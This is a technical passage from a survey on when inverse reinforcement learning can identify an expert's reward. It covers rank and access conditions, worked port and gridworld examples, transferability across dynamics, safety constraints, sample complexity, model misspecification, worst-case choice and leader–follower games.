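Their Theorem 3 gives a necessary condition, which they call full access. There must be a single number of steps after which the agent could be in any state. Being able to reach every state eventually is not enough, because some states might be reachable only after an even number of steps and others only after an odd number.

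This condition fails in periodic environments, such as the chessboard grid without walls, where the extra reward for white squares remains undetermined even with a deadline. It also fails if the agent can never return to its starting state, as with the ship that leaves its dock permanently.

By Theorem 4, the reward is identified up to a constant if the environment has both full access and full action rank at horizon N. Each sequence of actions gives a list of the expected discounted number of visits to each state, and full action rank means that the lists for all possible sequences span |S| dimensions. If the environment has full access but not full action rank, the reward is not identified.

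The proof uses the fact that the soft Bellman equation holds for every action, including unlikely ones:

V(s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')|s,a] − log π(a|s),

where V(s') is the value one step later. Following any sequence of actions from the start expresses the initial value as the expected visits multiplied by v, plus known terms. Each sequence gives another expression for the same initial value, and |S| independent ones determine v up to a constant.

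For deterministic dynamics, Cao and colleagues give a simpler sufficient condition: the agent can reach every state from the start, and two routes from the start back to itself have lengths with no common factor greater than 1. Staying at the start for one step counts as a route of length 1. If every state is within d steps of the start and the two routes have lengths m and n, any horizon of at least d + mn is long enough.

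The paper's example of this has three states. P leads to Q or R, R leads to Q, and Q leads back to P. The routes P–Q–P and P–R–Q–P have lengths 2 and 3, so a horizon of 7 is enough, but without discounting, 5 decisions are enough. The paths PQPQP, PQPRQ and PRQPR visit P, Q and R (3,2,0), (2,2,1) and (2,1,2) times, and these vectors are linearly independent. With 4 decisions, the vectors span only two dimensions.

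This environment fails the decomposability condition because no state leads to both P and another state. Demonstrations in this environment would not identify even a state-only reward if the task were endless, but with a deadline they identify a reward that depends on actions.

For random transitions, adding Corollary 4's requirement on the number of independent actions in each state is sufficient. Random environments that do not meet this requirement may still qualify, but the observer has to check full action rank directly.

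The method requires knowing the reward for the final state. If that state brings an additional reward h(s) that the observer leaves out, the time-independent reward r(s,a) + γE[h(s')] − h(s) fits every decision exactly. A wrong final reward therefore has the same effect as a wrong anchor, and the observer cannot detect it from the demonstrations.

The expert must also know the deadline and respond to it. Far from the end, its policy hardly changes between steps, because each additional step before the deadline multiplies the deadline's effect on the values by at most γ. An observer who sees only the early part of long episodes is therefore in nearly the same position as one observing an endless task. Cao and colleagues add that the observer needs many episodes to learn a policy that varies with time, whereas one long trajectory is enough in an endless task.

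### Rewards built from known features

The observer can instead restrict the reward, commonly to a weighted sum of known features, such as distance travelled and fuel burned, with unknown weights. Two such rewards fit one expert equally well only if their difference is an averaged shaping term. Data from one environment therefore identify the reward up to a constant exactly when no weighted sum of the features is a non-constant averaged shaping term. State-only rewards are the special case with one feature for each state, where this requirement becomes the completeness condition.

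Features may depend on actions. In the two-state example, suppose the reward is g for being in Y plus m for moving in either direction. The log-odds of moving over staying are m + γ(V(Y) − V(X)) at X and m − γ(V(Y) − V(X)) at Y. Their average is m, and g then follows from the values. The observer can identify this action-dependent reward from a single environment because they assume it has only two unknowns, g and m, instead of one for each of the four state-action pairs.

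But those two features can fit any policy, so the observer cannot tell from the data that the features are wrong. Suppose the agent's true reward is −2 for leaving Y and 0 for every other action. The average of the log-odds is then −1, and the observer wrongly concludes that the agent gets −1 for moving in either direction and some positive reward for being in Y. When there are more states than features, the wrong features usually fit the policy badly enough for the observer to notice.

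Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition for combining known features with demonstrations from two experts. In the investment model, the true reward is a weighted sum of three features: the firm's output, its capital after depreciation, and its investment, which counts as a cost. The demonstrations alone left 248 free parameters. With the features known, the condition's matrix reached its full rank of 803, so the observer could recover all three weights exactly. No combination of these features is constant, so the observer could also determine the added constant that usually remains unknown.

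### Rewards that change over time

If the reward can change at every step, a deadline no longer helps, because each step adds another |S| free numbers. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) therefore look for the simplest sequence of rewards that explains the policy, using two definitions of simple.

Under the first, the reward switches as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extending each period for as long as one constant reward can explain it before starting another. They prove that it finds the minimum number of switches in polynomial time.

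The minimum number of switches does not always determine the rewards. For example, if the last period has only one decision, then for any function h of the state, adding h(s) to the final reward and h(s) − γE[h(s')] to every earlier one changes neither the policy nor the number of switches. Every period has to be long enough for the deadline to identify its reward.

Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 5-by-5 grid with 50 time steps and 5 switches. They scored the estimated switch times with an index that equals 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for random guesses.

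| Demonstrations | Agreement with true periods | Switches found |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.97 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| Exact policy | 1.00 | 5.0 |

With few demonstrations, the algorithm finds too few switches because a simpler sequence of rewards still fits the noisy estimate of the policy. On a grid with only 25 squares, eight million demonstrations give an average of 320,000 observations per square at each time step.

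The second definition of "simple" allows the reward to change at every step but requires it to be a mixture of a few unknown features. If the rewards for all time steps are the columns of a matrix, the number of features is the matrix's rank. Minimising the rank is hard in general, so the method uses a standard substitute that is much easier to minimise, the sum of the singular values.

In their test, the agent's interest in two places, home and water, drifted over time. They learned the rewards in an open grid and optimised them in two altered grids, one with barriers and the other with squares where the agent often got stuck. They then used average log-likelihood (closer to zero is better) to measure how well each resulting policy predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true reward.

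| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Optimal for a reward with randomly drifting weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Optimal for a reward fixed over time | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Copied from the open grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The low-rank reward closed about 94 per cent of the gap between the copied policy and the true optimum in the grid with barriers, and about 73 per cent in the sticky grid. The reward fixed over time did worse than the copied policy in both grids, although that method received the true features. The reward with drifting weights did worse than the copied policy in the grid with barriers. Both methods learn state-only rewards, so restricting the reward to states did not make them transfer well when their other assumptions or their estimates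 were poor.

These results support the low-rank assumption in a task where it was true by construction. An agent's real reward may still be more complicated than the simplest reward that reproduces its behaviour.

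## When the assumptions hold only approximately

The completeness condition and the rank tests give yes-or-no answers and assume that the observer knows the expert's choice probabilities exactly. In practice, the observer has to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of decisions, so the estimated reward can be useless even when the environment passes every test.

### Actions with nearly the same effect

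In the port environment, drifting leads to port 1 or port 3 with equal probability, and sailing leads to port 2. The demonstrations cannot rule out adding any multiple of (0, 1, 2) to the rewards. Suppose a weak current at port 3 now carries 2% of sailing ships to port 1, and sailing still leads to port 2 otherwise. At port 3, the transition probabilities for drifting minus those for sailing become (0.48, −0.98, 0.5), which is not a multiple of the difference at the other ports, (½, −1, ½). The completeness condition therefore holds, and exact choice probabilities would identify the reward up to a constant.

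With true rewards (2, 1, 0), γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the captain drifts with probability 0.5010 at ports 1 and 2 and 0.4965 at port 3. The log-odds differ by 0.018, and dividing this difference by 0.9 × 0.02 gives the correct value, V(1) − V(2) = 1. But the calculation depends on a difference of less than half a percentage point between the two probabilities.

If the observer records a frequency of 0.5065 at port 3, which is one percentage point too high, the same calculation gives V(1) − V(2) = −1.22. Relative to port 2, the estimated rewards are −1.22 at port 1 and +1.24 at port 3, while the true ones are +1 and −1. Suppose a new engine makes drifting always lead to port 1 and sailing always lead to port 2. The estimated rewards imply that the captain will drift with probability 0.25, but the true probability is 0.71.

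A sampling error of one percentage point is typical after 2,500 visits to port 3. To reduce the standard error of V(1) − V(2) to 0.1, the observer would need about 1.2 million visits there, even if they knew the frequencies at the other ports exactly. A current half as strong would require four times as many visits. Errors in the dynamics also affect the estimate. For example, an observer who wrongly thinks the current acts one time in a hundred will estimate V(1) − V(2) as 2.

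Cao and colleagues suggest detecting such cases by the ratio of the linear system's largest singular value to its second smallest, since the smallest is always zero because constants solve the system. The ratio is large when the estimates are unstable. For the matrix of the three ports' comparisons, it is about 6 with the earlier tide, which changed where drifting leads, and about 180 with the weak current.

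The reward is hard to estimate in one direction because changes in that direction hardly affect behaviour in the old environment. Testing how well the learned reward reproduces the expert's behaviour there will therefore not reveal the error.

### Angles between environments

A second environment does not help much if it is too similar to the first. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem using an approximate version of the disentangled reward. They call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under each of those dynamics, the policy that is optimal for the learned reward comes within ε of the best attainable objective for the true reward.

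Their example has two states, 0 and 1, with a reward of 1 in state 1 and none in state 0. In the first environment, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by β. Any positive β satisfies the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues, so knowing the exact policies in both environments would identify the reward up to a constant.

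But when β is small, a reward with the opposite sign explains both experts' behavior almost perfectly. In the first environment, the choice of action makes no difference. In the second, with β = 0.01, an expert with the true reward takes the special action with probability 0.498, compared with 0.502 for an expert with the opposite reward.

In a third environment, the agent can never leave state 1, and in state 0 one action stays while the other leads to state 1. An agent with the true reward leaves state 0 with probability 0.79 at each step, but one with the opposite reward leaves with probability 0.04. The loss is 4.81, averaged over the two starting states. (The paper's formula for this environment has s = 1 where s = 0 is needed. As printed, it would give a loss of 1.14.)

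Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how different two environments are by the principal angles between their shaping spaces. An environment's shaping space contains every function of the form Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')|s,a], so it has |S| dimensions. Principal angles generalise the angle between two planes. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one space and a vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen.

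The first angle is always zero, because both spaces contain the constants. The rank condition holds exactly when the second angle is greater than zero. In the example with β = 0.01, the second angle is about 0.4 degrees.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the learned reward is ε-transferable to all dynamics if the second angle is large enough and both experts are close to optimal for that reward (Theorem 3.10). They also prove that a reward learned from only one expert transfers to dynamics close to the original ones (Theorem 3.11). Villin and colleagues explain that "close" means the largest principal angle is small, and they use these angles to construct sets of dynamics for their experiments.

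A short calculation, separate from the published proofs, shows why the angles matter. Let e be the error in the learned reward after subtracting its average, and suppose that it lies within a distance δ of both shaping spaces. The angles between e and the two spaces must add up to at least the second principal angle θ, so one of them is at least θ/2. The length of e is therefore at most

δ / sin(θ/2).

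If θ is 90 degrees, the error is at most 1.4δ. In the example it can be about 300 times δ.

With a single expert, the error in the learned reward can be any shaping term from the old environment. Only the component of this error orthogonal to the new environment's shaping space can change behaviour there. If the error has length B and the largest angle between the old and new shaping spaces is θₘ, that component has length at most B sin θₘ. B can be large, so a guarantee also needs a limit on the size of the rewards, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume.

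They also prove that a policy's shortfall equals a measure of its difference from the optimal policy. With the entropy bonus, this measure is λ times the discounted total of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the two policies' action probabilities. An expert with a small shortfall under the learned reward must therefore act much like the optimal policy for that reward in the states the expert visits often. To extend this to every state, they assume that every policy visits each state with at least some minimum frequency.

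One algorithm for K experts finds, with high probability, a reward under which each expert is within ε̂ of optimal. It needs a number of steps proportional to K²/ε̂². Reported gridworld experiments support the theory.

### Safety constraints and other regularisers

Identification up to shaping can also fail if the expert obeys a safety constraint, or if the regulariser (the term that discourages deterministic choices) is not the entropy bonus. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) show this in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

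Their first example has one state and two actions with rewards 0 and 2. An entropy-regularised expert would take the better action 88 per cent of the time, but a rule limits this to 75 per cent. An observer unaware of the rule calculates a reward difference of log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. If the observer knew the rule, they could conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10, because any larger difference would lead to the same choices.

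The constrained expert behaves like an unconstrained one whose reward includes a penalty for the restricted action. In the example, the penalty is 2 − 1.10 = 0.90. An observer who ignores the rule will reproduce the behaviour exactly by including this penalty in the learned reward. But the penalty depends on the rule and, in larger problems, on the dynamics, so the learned reward may fail if either changes.

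The other example removes the rule and replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty of half the sum of the squared action probabilities. The expert then takes the better action every time, as it would for any reward difference of at least 1. In problems without safety constraints, identification up to shaping holds if the regulariser's slope becomes infinite as any action's probability approaches zero, so that the expert never excludes an action completely. Entropy has this property, but the squared penalty and the sparse Tsallis entropy used in some algorithms do not.

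Their Theorem 4.5 describes the general case. The observer can take any reward from ordinary shaping, add any non-negative multiple of the cost of each constraint that the expert exactly meets, and lower the reward by any amount for any action that the expert never takes.

A reward r(s,a) that must work under all dynamics has to be identified up to a constant. By their Theorem 4.12, this holds even if the reward must work only for all small changes to the dynamics, whatever the limits on the safety costs.

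They tested the effect of constraints on a grid of 36 squares with two restricted regions. The true reward was 0.5 on two squares and 0 elsewhere. They compared methods that accounted for the constraints with methods that ignored them. The reward could depend on the 20 squares at the edge or on all 36. The table gives the shortfall under the true reward, first with the constraints in place and then without them.

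| Method | With constraints | Without constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints known, 20 squares | less than 10⁻¹⁴ | less than 10⁻¹² |
| Constraints known, 36 squares | less than 10⁻⁹ | 0.0017 |
| Constraints ignored, 20 squares | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Constraints ignored, 36 squares | 0.010 | 0.59 |

Only the smaller class of rewards satisfies the rank condition for identification. The larger class can assign a reward to the restricted squares, so the observer cannot separate how much the expert values those squares from the penalty the constraint imposes. Among the methods that ignored the constraints, those using the larger class imitated the expert better but transferred worse. All of these methods learned from the expert's exact behaviour, so sampling error did not affect the results.

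### Actions and states missing from the data

An entropy-regularised expert gives every action a positive probability, but a finite dataset may not include them all. If the expert visits a state n times and never takes some action, the observer can be about 95 per cent confident that the action's probability is below 3/n, and therefore that its soft advantage is below −λ log(n/3). After 1,000 visits with λ = 1, this bound puts the action's soft value at least 5.8 below the state's, but the observer does not know how far below. A noiseless expert's choices give the same kind of inequality.

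The missing information matters when the dynamics change. Suppose a captain never steers onto rocks that would certainly ground the ship. The penalty for running aground might be 6 or 600. In a new harbour where the shortest route has a 1 per cent risk of grounding, the expected penalty would be 0.06 or 6. The captain might take that route in the first case but would probably avoid it in the second.

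States that the expert never visits are a more serious problem, because the observer sees no decisions there. A learning algorithm will still assign these states rewards, but the values may reflect only the algorithm's starting values or the way a neural network extrapolates. These rewards matter when a new environment makes the states reachable.

For a state-only reward, known dynamics can sometimes fill the gap. If the expert's choices elsewhere determine the values of a state x and its successors, the soft Bellman equation gives

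r(x) = V(x) − λ log Σₐ exp(γE[V(s')|x,a]/λ),

without any record of choices at x. This does not work for an action-dependent reward, because the observer has to know the choice probabilities at x as well.

### How quickly the error falls

In the 2023 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a sufficient number of demonstrations for imitation. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d features, that no feature exceeds R in size, and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy is within ε of the expert's objective if the observer has

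N = (32R²/ε²) log(2d/δ)

trajectories of sufficient length, with N rounded up. For 36 features with R = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 23,000 trajectories, each about 42 steps long if γ = 0.9. (They measure the objective as a discounted average per step.) For λ = 1, the same theorem limits the total difference between the two policies' action probabilities to an average of 0.45 per state. These guarantees apply to behaviour in the old environment, not to the reward.

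Halving ε in this formula requires four times as many trajectories. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour improve the rate for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They measure the error in the distribution of trajectories by Kullback–Leibler divergence, relative to the best reward in the class, and prove that it falls in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. Halving this error therefore takes only about twice as many demonstrations. For deterministic dynamics and a correct model, they also prove that no method can make the squared error in the reward weights fall faster than 1/n, up to logarithmic factors.

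The upper bound on the error in the weights also falls as 1/n, but it scales the error in each direction by the curvature of the loss, which is how much the fit worsens when the weights move in that direction. Errors in directions that do not affect behaviour count as zero. In the port environment with the weak current, the loss is almost flat along (0, 1, 2), so the measured error can be small even if the learned reward reverses the captain's preferences.

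This weighting also helps explain why the result does not require the expert to visit every state. Features that appear only in unvisited states hardly affect the loss, so errors in their weights matter little. To transfer the reward, a user still needs to know how flat the loss is in the directions that matter in the new environment.

The guarantees also hold if the expert's policy is not optimal for any reward in the class. In that case, more data brings the learned weights closer to those that fit the behaviour best, but it does not correct the wrong model.

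### A wrong model of the expert

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how wrong a model can be before it causes a large error in the reward. They define a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward into a policy. The observer assumes a model f, but the expert follows a model g. They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

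- If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then the rewards R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
- If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are also at most ε apart.
- Every policy that g can produce is one that f can also produce.
- The two models are different.

The first condition is the most important. If the observer finds a reward that explains the expert's behaviour under f, that reward must be close to the true one.

The distance here is a STARC metric. Each reward is replaced by the one with the smallest Euclidean length among all rewards that differ from it by potential shaping or S'-redistribution, which is then scaled to length 1. The distance is half the length of the difference between the two results, so it lies between 0 and 1. It is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

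An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), treated two rewards as either equivalent or not. The new definition also distinguishes small errors from large ones. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in inverse reinforcement learning.

A wrong discount is one way this can happen. Suppose the expert's discount is γ but the observer uses γ̂. If the reward is unrestricted, the observer's method may return any version shaped with γ̂, and

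γ̂Φ(s') − Φ(s) = (γΦ(s') − Φ(s)) + (γ̂ − γ)Φ(s').

The first term on the right does not affect an agent with the expert's discount. The second term rewards that agent for reaching states with a high potential if γ̂ > γ, or a low potential if γ̂ < γ. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so this term can outweigh the true reward even if γ̂ is very close to γ.

Reversing the sign of Φ reverses the preference, and two opposite rewards cannot both be close to the true one. As Φ grows, the STARC distance for at least one sign approaches a limit of at least 0.71. Therefore, if the agent's actions affect which states it reaches, the maximum-entropy model with the wrong discount is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.7.

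The error can be much smaller if the reward is state-only. In the three-state environment with the wait action, let A and B have rewards of +1 and −1 relative to S, and let the true discount be γ = 0.9. An observer who assumes a discount of 0.99 calculates +0.99 and −0.83, and one who assumes 0.5 calculates +1.12 and −2.48. Both observers order the three states correctly. The state-only assumption rules out most potentials, which also limits the error from a wrong discount.

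The learned reward can rank states in the wrong order if the observer misjudges the dynamics that the expert believes in when choosing. In the three-state environment without the wait action, suppose an expert wants to reach A but has an old map that swaps the destinations of a and b. The expert takes action b 86 per cent of the time and arrives at B. An observer who assumes that the expert knows the true dynamics concludes that B has the higher reward. This conclusion fits the data perfectly, so the observer cannot detect the error from them.

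The observer can also assume the wrong decision rule. Suppose the expert in the environment with the wait action is Boltzmann-rational, so it plans without an entropy bonus. With λ = 1, it goes to A with probability 0.56, goes to B with probability 0.09 and waits with probability 0.35. An observer who assumes a maximum-entropy expert infers rewards of +1.58 at A and −0.42 at B relative to S, instead of +1 and −1.

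The difference between A and B is still correct, but the inferred reward at S is too low by 0.58. The maximum-entropy model assumes that the expert values having several options at S. This expert does not, so the observer must infer a lower reward there to explain the same choices. Under both models, the same changes to the reward leave the policy unchanged, but the reward inferred from a given policy differs.

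Misjudging λ only rescales the learned reward, up to shaping and redistribution. The STARC distance between the learned and true rewards therefore remains zero, but the change of scale still affects an agent with an entropy bonus.

The metric depends on particular dynamics and a particular discount, so a small distance measured in the training environment does not show that a reward will transfer. In the three-state loop, the shaped reward tabulated as r'(s,a) is at distance zero from the true reward under the old dynamics, but it fails when a and b are swapped.

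Researchers have tried to make the models more realistic by adding known human limitations or by learning the decision rule from data. The second approach has its own identification problem, because a preference for simple explanations is not enough to learn both the reward and the decision rule from a single dataset (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018, cited in Skalse and Abate).

### Choosing for the worst case

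If several rewards remain possible, the observer can look for a decision that works reasonably well for all of them. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use "feasible set" to mean the set of rewards that fit the available information. They define an application by the choices available and the loss each choice would cause under each reward. For transfer, the choices are policies in the new environment, and the loss is how far a policy's return falls short of the best return there.

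Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and optimise it as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. They call that smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the application. If it is too large, the observer needs more information or must accept a weaker guarantee.

Suppose the original port environment leaves three candidate rewards, (2, 1, 0), (2, 2, 2) and (2, 3, 4), and the new engine lets the captain choose between ports 1 and 2. Port 1 is better by 1 under the first reward and worse by 1 under the third. A policy that always goes to the same port could lose 1 per step, while going to each port half the time limits the loss to 0.5 per step. This limit is the uninformativeness of the data for this application. For an application in the old environment, the same three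 rewards might cause no loss.

Lazzati and Metelli show that when the goal is to return a reward, the best choice may lie outside the feasible set, so the safest reward to report may be one that does not explain the demonstrations.

Their framework can also allow for an imperfect expert. The observer can include every reward under which the expert falls short of optimal by at most some amount t. A larger t gives more protection against a wrong model, but it enlarges the feasible set and can increase the worst-case loss. The best choice may be difficult to compute. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the narrower task of estimating how much better one policy is than another, and they illustrate it with a proof-of-concept experiment.

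### Another player in place of the dynamics

In a game, the result of an action depends on what the other player does, so the other player's policy has a similar role to the dynamics. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies repeated games in which a leader commits to a policy and an entropy-regularised follower responds. The leader wants to learn the follower's reward to choose a better policy.

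The follower responds only to its average reward over the leader's actions. For example, suppose a ranger patrols the north or the south of a park, and a poacher chooses where to hunt. The poacher gains g if the ranger is elsewhere and loses g if they meet. If the ranger patrols each area half the time, the poacher's average reward is zero in both areas, so the poacher hunts in each area equally often, whether g is 2 or 10.

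If the ranger then patrols the north 60 per cent of the time, a poacher with λ = 1 hunts in the south with probability 0.69 if g = 2 and 0.98 if g = 10. The ranger could not have learned which response to expect from any number of observations under the even patrol.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no single leader policy provides enough information. If the leader never changes policy while learning in these games, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below a fixed positive level with probability above one half, however many responses it receives (Lemma 2).

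Their algorithm therefore changes the leader's policy to learn more about the follower's reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the leader's loss after K interactions is at most of order d/√K, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that in some games every algorithm has a loss of at least order √(d/K) for some reward. Ignoring logarithmic factors, both bounds shrink as 1/√K, but the upper bound is larger by a factor of √d. In experiments that included a realistic anti-poaching problem, choosing informative policies improved both the estimate of the reward and the leader's results.
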